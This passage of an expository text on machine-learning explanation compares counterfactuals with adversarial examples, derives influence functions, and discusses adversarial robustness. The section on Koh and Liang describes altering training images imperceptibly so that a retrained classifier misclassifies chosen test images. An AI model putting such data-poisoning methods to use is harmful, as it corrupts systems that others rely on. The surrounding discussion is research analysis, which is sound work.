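The set-up favoured similarity, though, because every method used straight-line distance and every feature was free to change. A counterfactual search that minimises the sum of the changes and holds age fixed would probably agree less with an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues also did not check whether the favourable outcomes were correct. They end by wondering whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models, a question that can be answered only with the true labels.

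### The true label

Freiesleben uses a thought experiment to support treating the true label as the main difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Suppose an image classifier gives the correct label to every input that has one. It still has decision boundaries, so it still has counterfactuals. For example, given a picture of a 3, there is a nearest picture that it classifies as a 9. But it makes no mistakes, so it has no adversarial examples. Since a classifier can have counterfactuals without adversarial examples, the two can't be the same kind of thing. The same search can find both even though they differ, just as a search for the points where a curve is level finds both peaks and valleys.

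The argument holds for the definitions, but it leaves open how many of a real classifier's counterfactuals are also errors. The methods can't determine this, because none of the formulas above contains a true label. Freiesleben concedes that attacks on image classifiers achieve misclassification more or less by accident. A small change to an image usually doesn't change what it depicts, so a changed output is usually wrong. In a table with a few meaningful columns, a change that flips the output may well change the correct label too.

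A deeper objection is that some decisions may have no true label. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, separate predictions, such as "this digit is a 6", from prescriptions, such as refusing bail. Others can check a prediction against a fact, but they write that for prescriptions "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". If that is right, Freiesleben's criterion can't tell which counterfactuals are adversarial examples in loan decisions, where people most often want counterfactuals.

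The claim seems too strong for loans, because whether a borrower repays is a fact that the bank eventually learns. But the bank can only estimate the true label of an applicant it refuses. The objection is stronger in hiring, where people may disagree about what makes a good employee.

### How close is close enough

Freiesleben's other difference is that a counterfactual, strictly defined, is the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example need only lie within some chosen distance ε of the original input. The loan applicant is 1.6 away from the boundary, so with ε = 1.5 there can be no adversarial example, but the counterfactual (3.96, 3.28) still exists. With ε = 2, any approved point within that distance of the applicant is an adversarial example if the bank would be wrong to approve it. Attackers often prefer a point well past the boundary because such examples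 are more likely to fool other classifiers too.

One reason for an explanation to use the closest point is that a more distant one can include changes that the decision didn't require. Suppose the bank's records include gender and its rule ignores it. A woman with an income of £39,600 and savings of £32,800 gets the loan, and so does a man with the same finances. The man's record is a valid counterfactual, but if the bank showed it to the refused woman, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her.

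Few current search methods can guarantee finding the closest point. Leemann and colleagues relax the definition to include any sufficiently close input that changes the output, though a more distant one may be a worse explanation. Their definition makes every adversarial example a counterfactual, while the strict one excludes any that isn't the closest point. Freiesleben regards distance as the minor difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. This seems right, because an unnecessary change only makes an explanation worse, while an attack fails completely if the output is correct.

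### A change that people can recognise

Browne and Swift accept that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are mathematically the same, and look for the difference in what the features mean. They first reject two suggestions from Wachter and colleagues. One was that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread the change thinly over many features. But in 2019 Jiawei Su and colleagues found that, for most images, changing a single pixel could make a network choose a wrong class. Such a change is visible and as sparse as possible, yet it explains nothing. The other suggestion was that altered images are not "possible worlds". Other researchers have since printed such images, photographed them with poor cameras, and found that networks still misclassified them.

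Browne and Swift argue that "your income would have had to be £45,000" explains a refusal because income means something to the listener, as does an objectionable feature such as race. The redness of one pixel has no comparable meaning, so a counterfactual about pixels gives no insight into why a network labelled a picture "building". The same calculation could explain the label if it used meaningful quantities inside the network. For example, if a unit responded to hubcaps, the explanation could be that the label would have been "car" had that unit been more active. They note that this is difficult because, although researchers had found a unit that responds to various sports balls, they had also found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

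Freiesleben answers with counterexamples from work on both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. In 2019, Vincent Ballet and colleagues made adversarial examples for tables of financial data by changing clearly named features that experts consider irrelevant. Other researchers have made understandable counterfactuals for images without first extracting concepts from the network.

The image cases weaken Browne and Swift's criterion only if each input feature must have meaning on its own. Freiesleben reproduces a counterfactual that turns a handwritten 6 into a 5 by changing the line at the lower left. The line has meaning even though its individual pixels don't, and anyone can see that the classifier uses it to tell the digits apart. The criterion therefore holds when applied to the whole change. The financial cases are a stronger objection, because in them a change that everyone understands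 still causes the classifier to make an error. They suggest that the criterion identifies changes that explain the classifier's decision, and that some of these changes also produce errors.

### Purpose and size

According to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the main difference is that people make adversarial examples to fool a model and counterfactuals to explain it. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) also holds that the terms are not interchangeable, because attacks often aim far past the boundary for a confident error and rarely consider whether the result is realistic or achievable. Both papers describe common practice accurately, but if intent defined the terms, the same input could be an adversarial example when one person used it and a counterfactual when another did. Freiesleben points out that a dishonest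 applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and that an attacker may want a realistic input because it is harder to detect.

Altmeyer and colleagues separate the two by the size of the change, explicitly departing from Freiesleben. Their training procedure runs a counterfactual search from each chosen training example. It treats the last point at which no feature has moved by more than a set amount as an adversarial example, and the end point of the search as a counterfactual. This is convenient because one search supplies both and no new labels are needed. But a limit on the largest single change would exclude Su and colleagues' one-pixel attacks, which change one pixel by a large amount. It would also count a small but real improvement as adversarial, such as the last £100 of savings that a borderline applicant needed.

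### Two more pets

In Freiesleben's test case, a woman applies for a loan through a bank's website. The classifier has learned from past records that people with more pets repay more often, perhaps because people who can afford pets tend to have more money. She declares two more pets than she has and gets the loan. In the loan example, if the bank added 4 points for each pet and the applicant had none, two invented pets would raise the score from −8 to exactly 0.

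Two more pets don't change the applicant's finances, so if the classifier was right to refuse her before, it is wrong to approve her now. By the true label, the changed input is an adversarial example. But "with two more pets you would have got the loan" is also a correct counterfactual that anyone can understand, and it would be useful to an auditor. The true label and Browne and Swift's criterion don't conflict here, because the same input is both a classifier error and an explanation of the classifier's behaviour.

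The case also exposes a gap in the definition. Freiesleben assigns the true label to a list of feature values, but an honest applicant may have the same income, the same savings and two real pets, and may repay. The list alone then has no single true label. Calling the false declaration an error requires considering the person who made it. If she bought two pets, her form would be truthful and her finances slightly worse, but the answer would be the same.

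### A 0 with stray dots

In Freiesleben's other scenario, a postal service pays the sender €5 for every letter its digit classifier misdirects. A sender adds scattered dots around a handwritten 0, and the classifier reads it as a 5. People still see a 0, so the prediction differs from the true label and the altered image is an adversarial example. Browne and Swift would also call it adversarial, because the dots have nothing to do with being a 5.

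The dots are clearly visible, however, so the example doesn't fit the 2014 description of an imperceptible change. It can still show an engineer that marks away from the pen stroke can change the output, and the engineer may decide to remove them before classification. It would be a poor answer to a customer who asked why a particular letter went astray, unless that letter had dots on it.

### A digit that readers dispute

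Suppose a search starts from a clear 4 and gradually closes the top of the digit until the classifier switches to 9. The image looks like real handwriting, and half of the people who see it read it as a 4 and half as a 9. Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example requires a true label, and there isn't one where even experts disagree, so this image doesn't qualify. It can be a counterfactual, and a rather reassuring one, because the classifier changes its output at about the point where people change their reading.

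The postal service still needs one label to route the letter. It could take a vote among readers, but then a single reader can decide whether the image is an adversarial example or a counterfactual. If three of five readers say 4, the classifier's 9 is an adversarial error, but if one of those three switches to 9, the same image becomes an ordinary counterfactual. Such disputes are probably common near the boundary between two classes, where both kinds of example lie. The share of votes for each class would describe such an image better than a single label does.

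### An approval that changes nothing real

Suppose the refused applicant learns that savings of £40,000 would be enough, borrows £20,000 from a relative, and puts it in the savings account. The input to the bank's classifier is now (3, 4), which it classifies as approved. The counterfactual was valid, but following it has not improved the applicant's ability to repay. The approval is an error by the true label, so the bank's advice has produced an adversarial example.

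Leemann and colleagues tried to avoid such advice. They imagine a bank where human experts make the final decision after seeing the classifier's score, so an applicant gains nothing by improving the score alone. They use the term "non-adversarial recourse" for advice that changes the true label as well as the classifier's prediction. They tested for it on four datasets about law school, credit, home loans and reoffending. Since they couldn't ask real experts about thousands of invented applicants, they simulated a committee with a separate classifier, which found the five most similar records using only some of the features and took a majority vote. If the first piece of advice didn't change the committee's decision, they extended the applicant's changes in the same direction, with up to five increases of 10% each.

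The three counterfactual methods did not convince the committee more often than the three attacks, which suggests that purpose does not separate the two kinds of example. DiCE, a counterfactual method, and PGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed distance, usually did best. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack often did better than Wachter and colleagues' original counterfactual method. This is likely because the attacks produced larger changes, which would be harder for people to make, while a method that seeks the smallest possible change stops as soon as the classifier's decision flips. Because a counterfactual changes as little as possible, it describes the classifier precisely but is fragile as advice, at least when someone else makes the final decision.

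Leemann and colleagues also tried penalising changes to some features more heavily, to steer the advice towards those that matter to the committee. This helped only slightly, and the classifier itself mattered more. When they trained logistic regressions on data in which a random quarter of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 5 percentage points, but the advice convinced the committee less often, across datasets and methods. The committee was a simple classifier, so the size of these effects might differ with real loan officers. Their direction fits the thought experiment about the perfect classifier, which suggests that fewer counterfactuals are errors as a classifier gets closer to the truth.

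## Influential training examples: what the boundary owes to the data

When Leemann and colleagues trained classifiers on partly wrong labels, the classifiers' advice convinced their simulated committee less often. The wrong labels had moved the boundary, because training fits it to the records. An influential example shows how a single decision depends on those records.

The basic measure is leave-one-out influence, the change in an output (a class, a score or a loss) when the bank removes one record and retrains the classifier in the same way. In the earlier loan example, deleting one old default raised the refused applicant's score from −8 to 1, so that default had an influence of 9 points. Most removals change the score slightly but not the class, so researchers usually measure scores or losses. Retraining once for every record is infeasible for large language models, according to *Under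 the Influence* (2026).

### Deriving the influence function

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Their method computes how fast the model's parameters change when a training record's weight changes slightly, instead of deleting the record and retraining.

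Let L(θ) be the average loss over all *n* records, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give one record *z* some extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

Each record already has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so ε = −1/*n* removes *z* completely. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

For a small ε the parameters move by only a small amount, Δ. The gradient of L was 0 at θ̂, and after the move it is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which gives the rate at which each part of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Leaving out terms that multiply ε by Δ, which are smaller still, gives:

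HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Substituting ε = −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing *z* on the parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters gives the effect on the score of an input *x*:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) is the record's pull on the parameters, and it is zero when a small change in the parameters can't alter the record's loss. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The parameters hardly move where the average loss curves steeply, because the other records hold them in place, but even a weak pull can move them a long way where the average loss is nearly flat. The factor ∇f(x) keeps only the part of the change that affects f(x).

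Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang measure how extra weight on a training record changes the loss on a test input, so a positive value means the record is harmful, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). Other authors reverse the sign and call a record with positive influence helpful.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. Neural networks generally don't, and Zhu and Cangelosi's review describes gaps between the estimates and the results of actual retraining.

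### A threshold at the mean

Suppose a classifier has one parameter, a threshold, and labels any input above it positive. Training sets the threshold to the mean of the training values. If those values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the threshold is 4. Removing the 10 and retraining lowers it to 2.

The loss is ½(t − z)², because the mean minimises its average. The gradient of the loss for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The estimated change in the threshold is (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, so the influence function predicts a threshold of 2.5 instead of the exact value, 2.

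Removing the training example at 10 lowers the threshold to 2 after retraining, while the influence function estimates 2.5. An input of 3 changes from negative to positive under either threshold. An input of 2.2 also becomes positive after retraining, but the estimate leaves it negative, so anyone relying on the influence function would wrongly conclude that the 10 was not decisive for this input.

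The error comes from treating a curve as a straight line. If the 10 has weight *w* and the other values have weight 1, the threshold is (6 + 10*w*)/(3 + *w*). Its slope is 1.5 at full weight and rises to 2.67 as the weight falls to zero, but the influence function uses 1.5 throughout.

The same method can estimate the effect of altering a record by adding the effect of removing the old version to the effect of adding the new one. Changing the 10 to a 6 gives an estimated shift of −1, and the mean does fall by 1, to 3. The estimate is exact here because the number of records, and with it the total curvature, stays the same.

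### Correcting for the missing record

The Hessian in the formula still includes the record being removed. In the toy case, it counts four records although only three would remain. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use the Hessian of the remaining records instead. The pull of −6 is then divided by three rather than four, which gives a change of −2 and the correct threshold.

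For logistic regression and related models, the correction requires no new matrix inversion. The program multiplies each ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the record's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in the direction in which it pulls the model's parameters. In the toy case *h* is 1/4, so the ordinary estimate of −1.5 becomes −1.5 × 4/3 = −2. The factor is greater than 1 for any record with leverage, which explains why ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate a record's effect.

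For a set of records, Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the rescaled estimates for its members. This is quick but no longer exact, even for a mean. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the threshold to 1.5, but adding up the ordinary estimates gives 2.75 and adding up the rescaled ones gives 2.33. Recalculating the Hessian with the whole set removed would give 1.5, but a search through many sets would have to repeat that calculation for each one.

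Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions for five tasks involving images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training records, chosen at random or by similarity, and retrained to find the true effect. The rescaled estimates were close to the true effect in nearly every case, whereas the ordinary ones were usually too small. On pictures of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates also ranked the removed sets in the wrong order of importance.

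The advantage was greatest when the model had many parameters relative to the number of records, because each record then contributes noticeably to the curvature. With plenty of records or a strong penalty on large weights, the two estimates nearly agreed. Some errors remained on the sound recordings, and the tests didn't include a neural network trained from end to end. Still, the correction adds almost no computation for the models tested, so there is little reason to leave it out.

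### What Koh and Liang found in 2017

Koh and Liang first checked their estimates against retraining. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, they removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retrained after each removal, and found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

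They then introduced a fault into the training data to see whether influence would reveal it. The data described about 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted soon after discharge. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the retrained model made wrong predictions for many other children. Inspecting the weights didn't help much, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a child. But for a misclassified child picked at random, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

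In another test, they gave a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label. Checking the most influential emails first corrected the labels faster than starting with the highest-loss emails or checking in random order.

Koh and Liang's experiment with altered training images attracted more attention. They retrained only the last layer of a network to distinguish dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they searched for changes to the training images, too small to see, that would make the retrained network misclassify the test image. Altering one training image was enough for 335 of them, or 57%. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

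Unlike an adversarial example, this attack moves the boundary and leaves the test image unchanged. The experiment shows that an accurate classifier can depend heavily on a few training images, and that people inspecting those images may not notice any tampering. It is weaker evidence about larger systems, because Koh and Liang had full knowledge of the model, retrained only one layer, and expected such attacks to become harder with more training data. They also found that the network's internal features for the altered images had changed a lot, so checking those features might detect tampering that people miss.

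### Support vectors

In a support vector machine, a few examples can completely determine the boundary. Training places the boundary where the margin, or gap, between the two classes is widest. Suppose the negative examples have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the positive ones 7, 10 and 12. The boundary is 5, halfway between 3 and 7, and these two examples are the support vectors. Deleting 1, 2, 10 and 12 leaves the boundary at 5, while deleting only the 3 moves it to 4.5.

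This follows from the hinge loss, which is zero whenever label × score is at least 1. The classifier's score is 0.5*x* − 2.5, which equals −1 at 3 and +1 at 7. At 12, label × score is 3.5, so a small change in the parameters leaves the loss at zero and the example has no influence on the fit. Where the classes overlap, examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary are also support vectors. In logistic regression, every example has some influence, but the influence shrinks as examples get farther from the boundary on the correct side.

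Influence functions work poorly with the hinge loss because it consists of two straight pieces that meet at a kink. The second derivative is zero on both pieces, so it doesn't indicate how close a support vector is to the kink. As a result, Koh and Liang's estimates for a support vector machine were much too large. When they replaced the kink with a very tight curve, for the influence calculation only, their estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining.

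Suppose there are two negative examples at 3 instead of one. Removing either leaves the other in place, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero, but removing both moves the boundary to 4.5. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes this as examples masking one another's effects, and notes that they can also reinforce one another. Influence therefore has to be measured for sets as well as for single examples.

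### The smallest set that flips a decision

Checking every set is impractical. With 400 records there are more than a billion sets of four, and at one second per analysis, checking them all would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, therefore estimate each record's influence separately, sort the records by influence, and take the top ones. They then remove this set and repeat the real analysis once. This proves that the conclusion can change by at least the amount observed, though another set of the same size might change it more.

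Their examples are economic studies rather than classifiers, but deciding whether a policy has a positive or negative effect resembles choosing between two classes. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on profit. In a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

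Broderick and colleagues also show that this fragility arises when the effect is small compared with the noise in the data. It can occur even when the model is correct and the data has no outliers, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily remove it. For a classifier, this suggests that a decision near the boundary can depend on a few ordinary records.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for a small set of training records whose removal would flip an individual prediction. Their simple algorithm adds up the records' estimated effects, largest first, until the predicted probability crosses the threshold. A slower version updates the parameters as if those records had been removed, recalculates the effects, and tries to shrink the set. They tested both on logistic regressions for five text datasets, using either word counts or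 features from the language model BERT.

For film reviews represented by word counts, the slower algorithm found a set for 78% of predictions. These sets averaged 151 of the 6,920 training reviews, and retraining without them almost always flipped the prediction. For student essays, the algorithm found a set for only 12% of predictions. Failure to find a set doesn't prove that none exists. In the toy case, with an input of 2.2, removing the 10 gives an estimated threshold of 2.5, and removing anything else would raise it again. The simple algorithm therefore stops without finding a set, even though one removal is enough to flip the prediction.

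Sometimes removing a single training example changed a prediction. The classifier wrongly labelled one favourable film review negative, but labelled it correctly after one unfavourable review was removed from the training data. The two reviews had little in common beyond mentions of sex and drugs. Someone contesting such a decision could reasonably argue that the training review was irrelevant to the one being classified.

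Relabelling a record usually has more effect than removing it, because relabelling removes the record's influence in one direction and adds influence in the other. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) compares the average size of the sets each method identified.

| Data | Training records | Records to remove | Records to relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 21,120 | 440.4 | 67.0 |
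| Film reviews | 6,920 | 636.8 | 138.5 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 411.6 | 49.3 |

The removal figures come from the slower algorithm described above. For film reviews, the figure is four times the earlier average of 151, so the size of a flipping set seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up such as the strength of the penalty on large weights. On the loan data, the relabelling paper's algorithm found a set for 61% of applicants, and retraining changed the prediction for 49%, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that changing fewer than 2% of labels "can always flip a prediction".

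All these searches add up separate estimates, so they can't capture interactions within a group, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) recommends recalculating the scores after every removal. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) avoids the estimates by putting a simple classifier on top of a neural network's features. Rerunning this classifier after each removal takes little compute, so every set the search returns certainly flips the prediction, though a smaller set may exist.

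### Why mislabelled outliers top the ranking

In the toy case, the 10 is the most influential value for every input because it has by far the strongest pull. The same happens in logistic regression, where a record's pull is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the label opposite the recorded one. For a mislabelled record deep inside the other class, that probability is near 1, so its pull is close to the maximum for its features. If its features are also unusual, few other records offset its pull, and H⁻¹ increases its influence further.

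Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often the resulting explanations repeat the same training images. For a network that classified small photographs, they listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists could have contained up to 50,000 different images but contained only 4,869, and the network assigned an average probability of 0.511 to these images' labels. Many users would have been shown the same few odd images to explain quite different decisions.

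One remedy divides a record's influence on the test input by the size of its effect on the parameters as a whole, which favours records that matter specifically for that input. With this change, the lists contained about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928.

The original ranking was not a mistake, even though the more varied lists look better. The 10 keeps the threshold at 4, and an engineer looking for bad data needs to see it first. In a model with a single parameter, dividing by the total effect gives every record the same strength, so the 10 would no longer stand out. Barshan and colleagues accept that high-loss examples can be useful for debugging and recommend their measure for explanations to end users.

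### Choosing contrasting examples

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps outliers that resemble the input. It sorts influential records by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label, which gives four groups for the refused loan applicant.

| Group | Past borrower | Effect on the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Defaulted | Makes it more likely |
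| Support by contrast | Repaid | Makes it more likely |
| Oppose | Repaid | Makes it less likely |
| Oppose by contrast | Defaulted | Makes it less likely |

A borrower who repaid can make a refusal more likely, just as the 10 in the toy case is on the positive side but keeps the threshold high enough for an input of 3 to be negative. Nematov and colleagues compare such examples to counterfactual explanations, with the advantage that they are real cases. The comparison is loose because the selection doesn't require them to be the nearest cases with another outcome.

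AIDE first keeps only the records with unusually large influence. It then picks a few from each group that are highly influential, similar to the input and different from one another. The groups shown depend on the user's purpose. Users see both kinds of support when the prediction seems correct, support and opposition from opposite classes when it is ambiguous, and all four groups when it is wrong.

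In one case, a network mistook a fish for a dog. The training pictures of dogs that supported this prediction and those of fish that opposed it all included people. The fish pictures that supported it by providing a contrast did not. This suggested that the network associated people with dogs. Nematov and colleagues then found other fish pictures with people that the network had misclassified.

They also planted labelling rules, with some exceptions, in a collection of text messages. One rule labelled short messages containing a question mark as spam. For messages covered by this rule, 88% of AIDE's supporting examples followed it, compared with 52% for ordinary influence functions and 22% for Barshan and colleagues' measure. A planted rule with exceptions produces many informative records with high loss, and Barshan and colleagues' measure gives such records less weight.

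The user study involved 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors. For a correct prediction, 88% of the more expert group and 87% of the others agreed that the explanation helped them understand it. For a wrong prediction, the figures were 88% and 67%, and everyone said that contrast helped. Nematov and colleagues deliberately left out rival methods because they feared participants would guess which answers the researchers wanted. The study therefore shows that people liked the explanations, but not whether they would have preferred them to a plain list of influential examples.

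### The boundary's location or its history

The training values 3, 4, 4 and 5 also have a mean of 4, so a classifier trained on them has the same threshold as one trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 and classifies every input the same way. For an input of 3, both classifiers have the same counterfactual, a value just above 4. But removing the 10 from its training set makes 3 positive, while removing any single value from 3, 4, 4 and 5 leaves it negative, because the threshold falls no lower than 3.67.

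Influence therefore depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the boundary. It describes how the boundary came to be where it is and how easily it could have been elsewhere. It doesn't give the boundary's location, so knowing that the 10 was influential isn't enough to work out that the threshold is 4.

The experiments on text also suggest that influence does not simply reflect an input's distance from the boundary. Yang, Jain and Wallace found that more confident predictions, which lie farther from the boundary, tend to need larger flipping sets, but that many confident predictions have small ones.

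Support vectors are a partial exception, because anyone who knows the values 3 and 7 and the rule for choosing the margin can work out that the boundary is 5. However, they are informative about location only because of that rule, and measuring influence may not identify them. If two examples lie at 3, removing either one leaves the boundary unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero even though together they fix one side of the margin.

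The history matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. A refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual how much more to save, but not that the bank's boundary rests on wrongly recorded defaults. A flipping set can point to those records, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong. When Yang, Xu and Yu mislabelled 30% of the loan records, the sets for misclassified applicants contained on average 11.6 mislabelled records and 22.9 correctly labelled ones. Several different sets may each flip the same decision, so the bank and the applicant could each present one that suits their case.

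## How adversarial robustness changes what nearby examples show

Training records constrain a classifier's decision boundary only in the directions in which they differ from one another. In other directions, the boundary can lie very close to real inputs, and the nearest counterfactual may then involve a change that means nothing to a person. Training the classifier to keep its boundary away from the data moves the nearest counterfactual further away and, at least for images, often makes it recognisable to a person.

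### The robustness radius

An input's robustness radius is the largest number *r* such that no change smaller than *r* alters the classifier's output. Every valid counterfactual therefore lies at least *r* away. If they all lay further away than that, *r* could be larger, so the radius equals the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The refused loan applicant has a radius of 1.6 in straight-line distance, or 8/7 if only the largest single change counts. Any counterfactual that a search finds sets an upper limit on the radius, and a proof that the output stays constant up to some distance sets a lower limit. (Some researchers also call a counterfactual robust if it survives a change of model, which is a separate property.)

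The nearest counterfactual may not be an error, because the change that alters the prediction may also alter the true label, so the nearest adversarial example can be further away. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) builds an artificial task in which each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A program could therefore recompute the true label after any change. In networks with as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts found counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the prediction also altered the true class.

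The opposite problem arises when the radius is too large. If £100 of savings separates people who repay from people who don't, a classifier whose output stays constant over changes of up to £1,000 is wrong about some of them. Ideally, a robustness test would allow exactly the changes that leave a human's label the same. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that nobody can define that set rigorously, so researchers allow every change up to a fixed size ε instead.

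Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right both unchanged and under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so testers run several strong attacks and count the inputs the classifier still gets right. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail.

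### Why the radius is so small in ordinary networks

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to near-linearity. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. Suppose a linear score gives these numbers weights of similar size. Changing each number by 8/255 of its range, in whichever direction helps the attack, then moves the score as much as changing one number by 96 times its full range. This explains attacks that spread invisible changes over a whole image, but not one-pixel attacks. For those, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point to "exploding gradients", the tendency of a small change to grow as it passes through a network's layers.

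Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data manifold. Suppose a classifier separates 9s from 4s using two numbers. The first, *u*, measures the top stroke and is positive for 9s and negative for 4s. The second, *v*, is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black, or 0, in every training image. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weight on *v* at its random starting value. If that value is −10, the score is *u* − 10*v*. The classifier makes no mistakes on the data, but a 9 at (1, 0) is only 0.0995 from the boundary. Its nearest counterfactual, (0.990, 0.099), is almost the same 9 with a slightly grey corner. If the weight were 0, the nearest counterfactual would be (0, 0), where the top stroke is halfway between a 9's and a 4's.

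A third group of explanations points to the number of input dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples more likely. Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, altered it until the network gave the class a probability above 90%, and measured how many independent directions the resulting images spread over. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. This describes the geometry of vulnerable networks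 well, but it doesn't explain why training produces it. The number of input dimensions can't be the whole cause, since robust and ordinary networks classify the same images.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), that images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that people don't use and that a small change can reverse. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63% of unaltered test images when the new classes were picked at random, and 44% when each class always became the next one on the list, compared with 10% for guessing. In the second version, the visible content of each training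 image pointed to the wrong class, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned also held for natural images.

According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups set out to rebut this result but ended up replicating and extending it. However, Preetum Nakkiran replied with attacks that fool a network but from which a new network learns almost nothing about unaltered images, so some adversarial examples are "just bugs".

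### The superposition account

In 2025 two groups traced adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose one feature overlaps with 400 others by 0.1 each. Raising each of the 400 by 0.025 raises the first by 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1, although the change has a straight-line length of only 0.5. This interference usually stays small because natural inputs activate few features at once, but an attacker can make it large by activating many together.

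Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were absent from the data, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition. Training the same networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. They could not set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network, so they relied on indirect measurements. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into individual features, reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately. A strong attack activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last layer as clean images did. Both findings are consistent with superposition causing the network's errors, but neither shows that it does.

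Stevinson and colleagues predicted the best attack on their artificial networks from the overlaps between features alone. Gradient search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1. The overlaps also explained when an attack on one network would fool another. When the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangements could differ.

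The relabelling experiment is consistent with both non-robust features and superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the invisible changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network could learn just as well. The artificial task is more informative because every input value counts towards the true class by a known rule, so the data contain no hidden predictive patterns. Networks with too few dimensions were still vulnerable, while those with enough were not. Adversarial examples can therefore occur without non-robust features in the data.

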